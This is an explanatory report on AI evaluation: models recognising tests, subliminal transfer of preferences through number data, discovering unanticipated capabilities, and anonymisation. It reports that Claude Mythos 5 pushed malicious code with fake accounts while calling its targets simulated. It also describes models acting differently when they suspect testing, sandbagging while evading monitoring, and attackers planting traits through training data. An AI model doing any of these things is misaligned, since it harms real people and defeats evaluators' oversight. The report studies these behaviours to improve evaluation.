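Real users often write informally and react to the previous answer, whereas test prompts tend to look planned. Li and colleagues' questions suggest other possible cues, such as whether the requester already seems to know what a good answer looks like and whether a slightly wrong answer would harm anyone. In 2024, evaluators hid an out-of-place sentence in a long text to see whether Claude 3 Opus could find it. The model noticed the sentence and remarked that someone might have put it there "to test if I was paying attention".

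A task can look useful and still be recognisable as part of a benchmark. On two benchmarks of realistic work, one made of software problems and one of professional tasks, GPT-5.4 answered "test" 0% to 5% of the time when asked about the likely motive for the request, but more than 89% of the time when asked where the transcript came from. It may have seen these benchmarks, or others in the same format, during training.

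#### How recognition distorts results

A model that recognises a test may behave well because someone is checking, or badly because nothing real seems to be at stake. In a test of ability, it may underperform on purpose or look for a way to cheat. In each case, the result does not show what the model would do in real use.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests but mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, and that it misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none it takes to be tests. It would then misbehave in 2% of tests but 8% of real conversations. A yes-or-no signal this accurate has an AUC of only 0.80, within the range Li and colleagues measured.

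A high AUC shows only that a model can recognise tests when someone asks it to. Some models also bring up the possibility of a test without being asked. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

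A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 3,000 responses from each of six models and found that more than 93.9% of them expressed no awareness of being tested. Yet probes trained on the models' internal activations could separate test prompts from real ones. As with race in chest X-rays, this does not show that the models use the information. Li and colleagues cite stronger evidence from several studies. When researchers altered the activations associated with awareness, the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

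#### Real people mistaken for part of a test

In July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that the attack did no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its talk of a simulation may therefore have been an excuse for the attack rather than its cause. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model describes the setting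 as simulated in its reasoning.

Newer Claude models attacked less often, but AISI found that they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The attack rate can't resolve the disagreement, because it would fall under either explanation. Counting only runs in which the model doesn't mention suspecting a test would help somewhat, but a model may recognise a test without saying so.

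### Preferences passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a language model can pick up another model's preferences from data that seem to have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment, which has four steps:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, and then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
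2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of examples.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings and 100 times each.

Nief and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both teacher and student. Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, a student mentioned them in up to 50.4%. Preferences for cats, eagles and owls also passed to students, but a preference for dolphins did not.

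The effect depended strongly on the general instructions given with each question. The student that reached 50.4% was trained and tested with the same standard instructions, which called it Qwen. When the test instructions called it ChatGPT instead, the best result was 19.9%, and with no instructions it was 13.1%. The preference was evidently tied to the wording that accompanied the numbers during training.

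Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. However, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found it with full fine-tuning in a much smaller model, Pythia-160M. LoRA is therefore not necessary for the effect, though it may make it stronger in some models.

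#### Does the student need the same base model?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started training from different random parameters, and they offered a mathematical reason why a shared starting point should matter. A simplified version goes as follows. Let *d* be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its preference, and let the matrix *J* describe how much each parameter affects the model's output on the number task. The teacher's output then differs from that of the untrained student by about *Jd*. One training step that reduces this difference changes the student's parameters by

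*ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*,

where *η* is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is *η*‖*Jd*‖², which can't be negative. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at worst sideways. The same parameters also influence what the student says about animals, so its answers may shift too. If the student starts from other parameters, the difference in output is no longer *Jd* and the guarantee is lost.

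This argument covers a teacher that acquired its preference through training. If an instruction supplied the preference, the teacher and student have identical parameters, so *d* is zero. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that training on the teacher's numbers builds the effect of a steering vector into the student. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that pushes a model's internal activations towards some behaviour.

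Tang and colleagues tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They compared each student with control students, which they had trained on numbers from a model without the preference:

| Relation between teacher and student | Students that favoured the animal more than every control did | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
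| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The increases are in the probability that the student names the animal. Even in the last two rows, the number of successful students was several times what chance could plausibly produce. The effect can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it is then usually tiny. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models tended to follow very long training, which made the students worse at ordinary language.

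In a second set of experiments, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next word. Companies often train small models this way. Preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in a related test, sharing a base model brought no consistent advantage. But this signal is less hidden, because the student's training data includes the probability the teacher gave to the word "bear", even in a text that never mentions bears. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculation, the student picked up much less of the preference.

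#### Why reading the numbers is not enough

The filtered numbers must contain some trace of the teacher's preference, because training on them passes it on. Part of that trace can be how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues counted how often a teacher used each number, then drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies. In Pythia models, these random lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the original effect. The share was only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, and earlier studies of larger chatbots found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. The order of the numbers seems to matter more in those models.

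A model that only reads the numbers doesn't seem to find the trace of the teacher's preference. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tried to recover the instruction that had given the teacher that preference. They showed GPT-5.4-mini examples of the numbers and had it propose instructions over many rounds, giving it a score for each earlier attempt. None of the 20 instructions it arrived at named the animal.

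Hu and colleagues' own method, SALVE, starts with an artificial instruction made of adjustable numbers instead of words. A training program adjusts these numbers until the model predicts the teacher's data as well as possible, and the model then puts the result into words. The method named the right animal in 18 of 20 cases. The researchers also prove that, with unlimited data and under mild conditions, no other instruction predicts the data as well as the one the teacher received. The data can therefore contain enough information to identify the instruction, but finding it took an optimisation over thousands of examples. The comparison with GPT-5.4-mini is imperfect because it is a different model from the Qwen teacher.

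The numbers contain almost no usable information about animals for a model that reads them, but much more for a training program. Training also changes the student's own behaviour rather than leading it to a conclusion about the teacher, and nothing in the training data explains the change. An author-recognition model, by contrast, outputs a name that a person can check. This matters for safety because the transmitted trait can be harmful. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which models passed on opinions of political figures and misaligned behaviour, and they warn that attackers could use such data to plant traits in other people's models.

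### A city inferred from distances

A model can also learn to state a fact that no document in its training data contains. For *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on sentences giving the distance or compass direction between a known city and a place with a name such as "City 50337". The five numbered places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away from them, and the distances contained small random errors so that the model could not recall them from memory.

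One distance places the unknown city on a circle around the known one. A second distance gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third can rule out one of them. GPT-3.5 had to work out the city without writing down any reasoning and without the distances in its prompt. It had seen them only during training, one at a time, in about 5,000 examples for each place. When asked which city the name stood for, it answered correctly 56% of the time. It could also use the answer, for example to pick a typical local food from a list.

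GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the distances were in its prompt rather than its training data. It could read at most 200 examples at a time and was not allowed to reason step by step. GPT-4 did better in early trials. The failure shows the limits of that test and of a 2022-era type of model. A current model that can write out calculations would probably find the city from a few distances. Subliminal learning is different because its signal has no meaning that anyone could reason about.

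The same study tested whether models could combine many unreliable examples. It takes at least 122 coin tosses to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, with 90% confidence. Treutlein and colleagues trained models on single tosses and then asked them about the coin. The researchers could identify the coin used in training from the probabilities given by 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4. But absolute accuracy was low, and models often failed on more complicated mathematical functions. In 2024 the researchers thought it unlikely that models could yet make such inferences in situations that matter for safety.

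Later results make the ability seem less unusual. Hu and colleagues cite 2025 work showing that models could sometimes describe a behaviour they had learned through fine-tuning. Desai and colleagues' authorship study may show the same process on a much larger scale. Claude Fable 5.2 presumably learned forum users' writing habits from posts scattered through its training data, and nobody had built a dataset to teach it those habits.

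### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

In October 2026 an internal Claude model found the origin of some numbers that had puzzled cryptographers for decades. Much of the web relies on digital signatures based on elliptic curves, with equations of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. A badly chosen *b* could make signatures easier to forge. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published its recommended curves with a 20-byte "seed" for each. Anyone can run the seed through a hash function, which scrambles it in a fixed way, and check that the result leads to *b*. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without saying how it chose them (Anthropic, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026).

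*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the current time in seconds. Claude worked this out in less than half an hour. The best available story until then, which turned out to be wrong, was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had hashed a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in 2023 without having remembered the exact words.

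The program took 20 bytes from the generator, tried them as a seed, and went on to the next 20 if the resulting curve was unsuitable. The most widely used curve, P-256, came from the 1,842nd attempt in a run that started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, wrote a separate program that follows this procedure and used it to obtain the published seeds.

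A match like this can't be a coincidence. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. With 10,000 attempts for each possible starting time, the generator would produce about 6 × 10¹¹ candidate seeds, out of 2¹⁶⁰ (about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸) possible seeds. The chance that an unrelated seed would be among the candidates is less than one in 10³⁶. Claims that a model recognised a test or inherited a preference rest on statistics from many trials, but here a single matching seed is enough. The model also couldn't have memorised the answer, because nobody had published it.

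No one could have found the starting time just by looking at the seed, but an ordinary computer could check the idea once someone thought of the clock. People had spent years searching for sentences because Solinas's colleagues remembered one. So the discovery seems to have depended more on trying the right explanation than on a skill that people lack.

It also answers an old suspicion that the NSA chose a seed to produce a secretly weak curve. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how the NSA could have searched for such a seed, if a large enough class of weak curves existed. Their method needed about 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed. Being free to start from any second in 1997 and 1998 provides about 26 bits, and choosing among the first 16 suitable seeds after each start adds four. The total is 30 bits, or about a trillionth of the options the method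 required. Valsorda says that specialists had no serious concerns about the curves even before this.

The procedure produces about twice as many suitable seeds as NIST published, and no known rule explains why the rest were left out. For P-256, the 876th attempt would also have worked. Valsorda suspects a bug or an extra use of the random number generator, but found no explanation that fits. The 30-bit estimate already allows for someone having skipped those seeds on purpose.

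## How can evaluators find abilities nobody thought to test for?

It was easy to check where the elliptic-curve seeds came from once someone had thought of the clock. Similarly, evaluators can fairly easily test whether a network can infer sex from retinal photographs, or whether a chatbot can identify who wrote an unpublished column, but someone has to think of the test first.

### Why ordinary tests miss abilities

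Evaluators mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark's creators have to think of each task and obtain correct answers for it. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) argue in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* that benchmarks therefore miss the "unknown unknowns", things their creators did not think to include.

People also assume that if experts cannot find something in the data, it is not there. Radiologists cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray, so developers of diagnostic models had little reason to check whether their models could infer it.

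A model can also gain an ability between versions. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports a test of whether GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, could tell where a photograph was taken. A system card describes how a developer tested a model and tried to make it safe. GPT-4V could usually identify no more than the city, and OpenAI wrote that this made it less likely that anyone could find a person's precise location with the model alone. By 2025 another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, was placing 61% of pictures that resemble social media posts within 1 km, so the reassurance in the 2023 card no longer held. The two tests used different photographs, so they don't measure how much the models improved.

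Even a test of the right ability can fail if the evaluator's elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools or training used to bring out what a model can do, is weak. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts speech, could classify speakers by age and gender. The model refused nearly every time, so the test did not show how accurate its answers would have been. Refusals also depended on the way a task was presented. GPT-4o tended to refuse one test of whether two recordings had the same speaker, but answered another that was essentially the same.

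Refusals can make a model appear to have lost an ability. A writer who commented on the online post *Claude doesn't know who you are* found that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised them as an article's author on the first attempt. Given the same prompt, Opus 4.8 guessed only after four rounds of persuasion, and its first twenty names did not include the right one. Yet Opus 4.8 had already recognised the writer from 500 words of a different text.

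A model that recognises a test may also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

### What system cards measure

OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V could name people in photographs of celebrities, members of Congress and OpenAI's own employees, who stood in for less public people. One type of test measured how often the model refused, and another measured how often it picked the right answer from five options. After OpenAI trained the model to refuse these requests, it refused more than 98% of them, and its accuracy was 0%. That accuracy score reflects the training, so it does not show whether the model could have recognised anyone.

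For questions such as "what job does she have?", OpenAI tested only whether the model refused, because they typically can't be answered from a picture alone. It took the same approach to speech. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) distinguishes attributes that "could not be determined" from audio alone, such as a speaker's race, occupation, personality, political views or intelligence, from those that a voice could plausibly reveal, such as accent and nationality. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse questions about the first group and to answer questions about the second cautiously. The share of questions it handled correctly rose from 60% to 84%.

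Refusing to guess someone's intelligence or criminal history is a sensible policy, since a wrong guess can do harm. But OpenAI based the division on an assumption about what voices contain, and the card reports no test of whether GPT-4o's guesses about the first group were better than chance. A voice can provide some information about someone's occupation without determining it. For example, accent, which OpenAI accepts as audible, may be a clue to a person's job or politics.

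These are the main tests of inferences about people in three of OpenAI's cards:

| Task | Model | What OpenAI measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a person in a photograph | GPT-4V (2023) | Refusals | Over 98% |
| Locating a photograph | GPT-4V (2023) | Accuracy | Usually no finer than the city |
| Naming a speaker from their voice | GPT-4o (2024) | Refusals when it should refuse | 98% |
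| Inferring traits from a voice | GPT-4o (2024) | Refusals or cautious answers | 84% |
| Handling personal data in voice chats | GPT-Live-1 (2026) | Safe responses | 96–97% |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), published in July with a new generation of voice models. Red teamers, testers who try to make a system misbehave, examined whether the models could identify speakers and sensitive traits. In the first round they tested versions without any safety training, which lets an evaluator measure what a model infers before refusals hide it. The card gives no figures for either ability.

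In September 2026 OpenAI similarly tested how GPT-6 Astra handles images, using disallowed requests that combined text and pictures. OpenAI scored whether the responses were safe, which again does not show what the model could infer.

Developers measure dangerous abilities when their own policies require it. According to the GPT-Live card, OpenAI's policy tracks biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Inferring facts about people is not on that list, so the policy does not require OpenAI to measure it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) also includes the tests of dangerous capabilities that the company's policy requires, along with tests of safeguards, honesty and alignment. Much of the public evidence about inference has come from academics and journalists. Lermen's deanonymisation research team, for example, was mostly at ETH Zurich, with one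 member at Anthropic.

The cards also describe some exploratory testing. For GPT-4o, OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries and asked them to look for new abilities as well as known risks. The company then turned some of their findings into repeatable tests. During testing, it also noticed that GPT-4o occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice, which it had not intended.

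Many of GPT-4o's audio tests used a synthetic voice to read existing text questions aloud. These tests can't show what a model could infer from a real voice, such as the speaker's age or health, because there is no real speaker whose details evaluators could check.

*HearSay Benchmark* (2026) uses a better design to test what audio models infer about speakers. It records refusals separately from correct answers, so a refusal does not count as inability. The researchers also asked models the same question with only a transcript of the speech. If a model can infer an attribute from the recording but not from the transcript, the information must come from the sound of the voice.

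### Scanning every recorded attribute

Evaluators can search more widely by taking a large dataset and testing for every attribute in its records. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) did this for three attributes in tissue from all over the body. The study used 1.3 million microscope slides from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. All the slides had the standard pink and purple stain that pathologists use for diagnosis.

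Pathologists have examined such slides for more than a century, and researchers had reported scattered differences between groups. Sex differences in the nuclei of nerve cells, for instance, have been known since 1949. But nobody had checked systematically how much ordinary slides reveal about a patient's sex, age and race.

The researchers covered 25 organs. When testing for sex, they left out six, such as the prostate and the uterus, because only one sex has the organ or because nearly all the patients were of one sex. That made 19 tests for sex, 25 for age group and 25 for self-reported race, 69 in total.

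They cut the slides into small tiles and ran them through an existing pathology model, which turned each tile into an embedding of 384 numbers. They did not train this model further. For each combination of organ and attribute, they trained a small network to weigh the tiles from a patient's case and predict the attribute. They trained on 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%, repeating this for ten random splits. For age and race, which have more than two groups, the AUC averages how well the network distinguished each group from all the others.

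| Attribute | Average AUC | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.828 | 0.970 (stomach) | 0.594 (pancreas) |
| Age group | 0.733 | 0.882 (breast) | 0.545 (pancreas) |
| Self-reported race | 0.662 | 0.793 (skin) | 0.526 (pancreas) |

An evaluator who had tested only pancreas slides would have concluded that networks can infer almost nothing about these attributes from tissue. But the pancreas had the fewest cases, 925 compared with 60,496 for the colon and rectum, so the networks may have had too few examples to learn from.

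The age scores could be slightly too high. The researchers split the data by patient for sex and race, but by case for age, because people age between visits. Someone with two biopsies could therefore appear in both the training and the test data. Patients averaged 1.27 cases each, so this probably matters little for most organs.

#### Controls for group size and diagnosis

Groups of different sizes could have distorted the results, so the researchers retrained the networks with balanced numbers from each group. The average AUC fell by only 0.006 for sex, 0.007 for age and 0.018 for race.

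Diagnosis could also explain the results, because diseases affect some groups more than others. In the breast slides, for example, 30% of patients with one type of benign lump were aged 20 to 34, compared with 10% of all breast patients. A network that recognised the lump could guess that the patient was young without detecting any other sign of age.

The researchers used a language model to extract the diagnoses from pathology reports and sorted them into clusters of similar wording. They measured how well the networks distinguished patients by sex, race and age within each cluster. The average AUC fell by 0.010 for sex, 0.012 for race and 0.022 for age. When they assigned patients to clusters at random, the AUC hardly changed, so the small drops seem to come from diagnosis.

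A stricter test used diagnosis in training too. The networks learned from sets of cases that had similar diagnoses but came from different demographic groups. Their average AUC for sex was 0.697, compared with 0.822 for the networks trained on balanced numbers. Nearly all of this drop came from the change in training method. Control networks trained on similar sets without matched diagnoses scored 0.702. In the same comparison, the effect of diagnosis was 0.017 for age and 0.013 for race.

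Some signals remained strong in the matched training, with an AUC of 0.865 for sex in stomach tissue, 0.816 for age in breast tissue and 0.728 for race in skin. Skin pigment could plausibly explain the last result, but so could differences in which parts of the body doctors sample. Chen and colleagues did not locate the features the networks used. All the slides came from one hospital system, which stained and scanned them centrally. This reduces differences between machines, but it also means nobody knows how well the networks would do elsewhere.

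### False finds in a wide search

Once a hospital has embeddings of its slides, it can test for another attribute by adding a column of labels, such as insurance type, smoking or postcode. It could soon run hundreds of tests, and some would succeed by chance.

Suppose the hospital uses the usual 5% significance level to test 200 attributes that the slides contain no information about. It should expect about 200 × 0.05 = 10 false finds. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting none is 0.95²⁰⁰, or less than one in 28,000.

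Now suppose the slides do reveal another 20 attributes, and each has an 80% chance of passing the test. The hospital would find about 16 of them, so 10 of its 26 finds would be false. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% level by the number of tests. That removes nearly all the false finds, but many real ones too. Retesting the 26 finds on new patients works better in this example:

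| Procedure | Real attributes found, out of 20 | False finds, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| One test at the 5% level | 16 | 10 |
| One test with the Bonferroni correction | 4 | 0.05 |
| A test at the 5% level, then a retest on as many new patients | 13 | 0.5 |

These are expected numbers for a standard test if the hospital can find enough new patients. Delavari and colleagues used a similar two-stage design when they retested nine features of the retina and kept five.

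A retest removes flukes but not artefacts, so each find that survives it still needs checking for shortcuts.

### Probing embeddings

The small networks at Mount Sinai worked much like probes, because they used the embeddings of a model that the researchers left unchanged. Running a large model over all the images takes the most computation, but an evaluator has to do it only once, and each probe after that takes little.

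A probe can detect information that a model would not give in an answer. If a general model refuses to guess a speaker's age, or guesses badly, a probe may still find the age in its internal activations. Probing requires access to those activations, so usually only the developer can probe a closed model.

Different methods of searching an embedding can give different results. Cajas and colleagues applied 13 detection methods to embeddings of chest X-rays from Stanford and Boston. Three of the methods were prone to false alarms. Of the other ten, three or four detected race in the Stanford images, depending on which image model had produced the embeddings, and two detected it in the Boston images. Yet Gichoya and colleagues had trained networks that identified race in the same two collections with an AUC of at least 0.94. The embeddings may have lost some of the information, but an evaluator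 who required most of the methods to agree would have missed an attribute that networks can identify accurately from the X-rays.

Probes need labels, so they can test only for attributes that someone has recorded. Evaluators can partly get around this by sorting the embeddings into clusters and then looking for what the members of each cluster have in common. Cajas and colleagues mention two methods of this kind, GEORGE and Domino, which look for hidden groups of cases on which a model makes systematic errors. A cluster might consist of patients with the same job or the same unrecorded illness. Someone would still have to work out what the members share, and a weak signal may not produce a visible cluster.

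### Letting a model propose the tests

People could also hand the job of thinking up tests to a model. In Automated Capability Discovery, the method that Lu and colleagues developed, one model acts as a "scientist" and examines another, the "subject". The two can be the same model. The program repeats four steps:

1. It shows the scientist a random selection of the tasks found so far. The first ones are trivial, such as repeating a greeting.
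2. The scientist proposes a new family of tasks. It writes instructions for the subject and a program to score the answers, and adjusts the difficulty after seeing how easily the subject solves them.
3. The program finds the most similar existing tasks by comparing embeddings. The scientist then decides whether the new family is interestingly different and discards it if not.
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. The program records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

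With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad areas, at about $0.10 per task. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

GPT-4o judged the answers that a simple rule could not check. People surveyed considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and the automatic scores agreed fairly well with human judgements (F1 score of 0.86). The automatic judge was slightly too generous, and agreement was lower on the hardest tasks, which are the most likely to involve an unexpected ability.

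The choice of scientist made a large difference. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist and GPT-4o still as the subject, the method found 2,873 new tasks in 46 areas, including more unusual ones such as designing a language for creatures that communicate by echolocation. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several models as scientists.

After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of GPT-4o's proposals still counted as new. The researchers take this as a sign that the search had not yet found all of the model's capabilities. But a new task does not always require a new ability, and a model can invent puzzles indefinitely, so the rate might never fall to zero.

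*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) extends the method's instructions to ask the scientist for tasks that could reveal surprising capabilities or failures and that separate stronger models from weaker ones. The scientist may also predict whether the subject will succeed. An evaluator could then read only the results that contradict these predictions, instead of thousands of tasks.

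These methods are less suited to finding inferences about real people and places. Lu and colleagues used only text, and the scientist had no internet access, so it had to invent its test material. A paragraph it writes has no human author to identify, and a patient it invents has only the symptoms it thought of. Discovering an unknown link, such as the one between retinas and sex, requires data from real people.

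An evaluator could get around this by giving the scientist real data with many recorded attributes and letting it choose which combinations to test. The search would cover far more questions than a person would have time to ask. It would also produce more false positives and still miss any attribute that the records do not contain.

### Asking for open-ended guesses

People know many facts about themselves that no dataset records. An evaluator can give a model their data without restricting what it infers, then ask them which inferences are correct, as the researchers did in the studies of phones and online dossiers. Nobody has to choose the attributes beforehand, so this method is the closest match to the problem of finding abilities nobody thought to test for.

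The main weakness, as in the phone study, is that a vague guess fits many people. One remedy is to mix in guesses that the model made about a stranger. If participants mark 50% of the guesses about themselves as accurate, but also 35% of those about the stranger, only the 15-percentage-point difference is evidence that the model inferred something from their own data.

Participants also can't reliably mark guesses about things they don't know about themselves. Someone with an undiagnosed illness would mark a correct guess about it as wrong. Evaluators could follow up such cases years later, but they would have to keep sensitive guesses about people's health until then.

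### Repeating a private test on every release

Any new release can bring new abilities, so evaluators need to repeat their search. Piper tries the same kind of test on each major new model, which is how she discovered that Opus 4.7 could recognise unpublished writing. Using a fixed test lets evaluators see what has changed between models, and keeping it private keeps the answers out of the training data.

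Desai and colleagues did this on a larger scale with their unpublished conference reviews. According to a Chinese news report by 一水 (2026), *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*, Claude Fable 5.2, the best model they tested, did almost equally well on 398 private reviews from other conferences, naming 56% of the reviewers. The margin of error is about five percentage points, so repeating the test could detect a moderate change from one model to the next, whereas a test with half a dozen texts could detect only a very large one.

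Such a test is hard to keep private. Evaluators who run it on a company's model send the company the text, so they need an assurance that the company will not train on it. Publishing the results may also change later results. For example, one suggestion is that Claude names Piper because she is known for this game.

Evaluators should also keep the prompt the same, but they can then mistake a new refusal for a lost ability, as the case of Opus 4.8 shows. They can run the fixed prompt for comparison, count refusals separately, and then try other prompts to see how much the model can do.

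### Estimating how much remains undiscovered

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. Evaluators could apply this method, called capture-recapture, to unexpected inferences.

As an illustration, suppose two teams independently search the same model. The first finds 30 inferences and the second finds 20, with 12 in common. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the inferences that exist, its 20 finds imply a total of 50. In general, the estimate is

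*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that the teams found and *m* is the number they have in common. Together the teams know of 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different inferences, so about 12 would remain undiscovered. With numbers this small, chance alone could easily move the estimated total by ten in either direction.

A larger problem is that some inferences are easier to find than others. Both teams will probably think of testing for age and sex, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose the true total is 100, made up of 20 easy inferences and 80 hard ones:

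| | Number that exist | Found by the first team | Found by the second team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 18 (90%) | 12 (60%) | 10.8 |
| Hard | 80 | 12 (15%) | 8 (10%) | 1.2 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 20 | 12 |

The teams would report the same results as before and estimate a total of 50, but 62 inferences would remain undiscovered instead of 12. Teams that have read the same papers or use the same model to propose tests will overlap even more. If one team specialises in images and the other in text, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

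The count also depends on what the teams treat as one inference, since "age" and "over 65" could count as one or two. A small overlap between teams with similar methods still suggests that much remains to be found, but a large overlap is weaker evidence that the search is nearly complete, because both teams may have missed the same hard cases.

### When a search finds nothing

A failed search shows only that the method used did not find the ability, as when Korot and colleagues failed to predict age from retinal photographs. A report of a failed search is therefore useful only if it states which model the evaluators tested, what prompts and tools they used, how many examples they had, and how often the model refused.

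Evaluators can also test the search method by including an attribute they know the data reveal. If a method cannot detect a patient's sex from retinal photographs, its failure to detect a disease is weak evidence that the photographs don't reveal it. A method that passes this check may still miss weaker signals.

Developers have begun to acknowledge a similar limit in their tests of model behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI added a note to the Astra card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low instead of very low, because incidents in cybersecurity tests made the company less certain. Developers could treat unexpected inferences the same way. If a journalist finds an ability that a developer's tests missed, the developer has reason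 to raise its estimate of how many others those tests missed.

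## Can the unwanted information be removed?

Someone who learns that a dataset reveals too much can try to remove the unwanted information before sharing the dataset. The usual first step is to delete names, addresses and other obvious identifiers, which software can do automatically.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested this on invented interviews about work, each based on public facts about a real person. They chose 143 transcripts that at least one of 12 AI set-ups had traced to the right person, then used software to mask the names of people, places and organisations. At least one set-up still identified the right person from 85.3% of the transcripts, and the average success rate fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%. The software changed 0.42% of the characters and left ordinary phrases in place, such as a description of someone's role on a project and how long it lasted.

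When many weak cues point the same way, deleting some of them makes little difference. In the earlier example of a vote among 400 independent cues, removing 100 lowers accuracy only from 98% to 96%. Accuracy doesn't drop to 60% until about six cues remain. Gichoya and colleagues found the same problem with images when filtering and cropping X-rays failed to hide patients' race.

Cues can also duplicate each other. Someone who mentions both their current age and how old they were when the first iPhone came out has revealed their age twice, so deleting one statement doesn't hide it.

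Wen and Li also replaced identifying details with plausible false ones. This cut the average success rate to 34.2%, but several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details also make an interview less useful for research.

### Guessing and rewriting

A better method is to find out what a model can infer from a text and rewrite the passages responsible. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, describe a procedure with three steps:

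1. One model reads the text and guesses the writer's age, sex, location and five other attributes, giving its reasons.
2. A second model uses those reasons to remove the clues or make them more general.
3. The first model guesses again from the new version. The process stops when it can no longer infer the attributes, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The researchers tried this on 426 Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 making the final guesses. It guessed 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original comments and 66.3% after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked the identifiers. After GPT-4 had rewritten the comments, it guessed 45.3% correctly with three rounds of rewriting and 41.6% with five. The guesses used during rewriting were important, since the final accuracy after five rewrites was about 10 percentage points higher without them.

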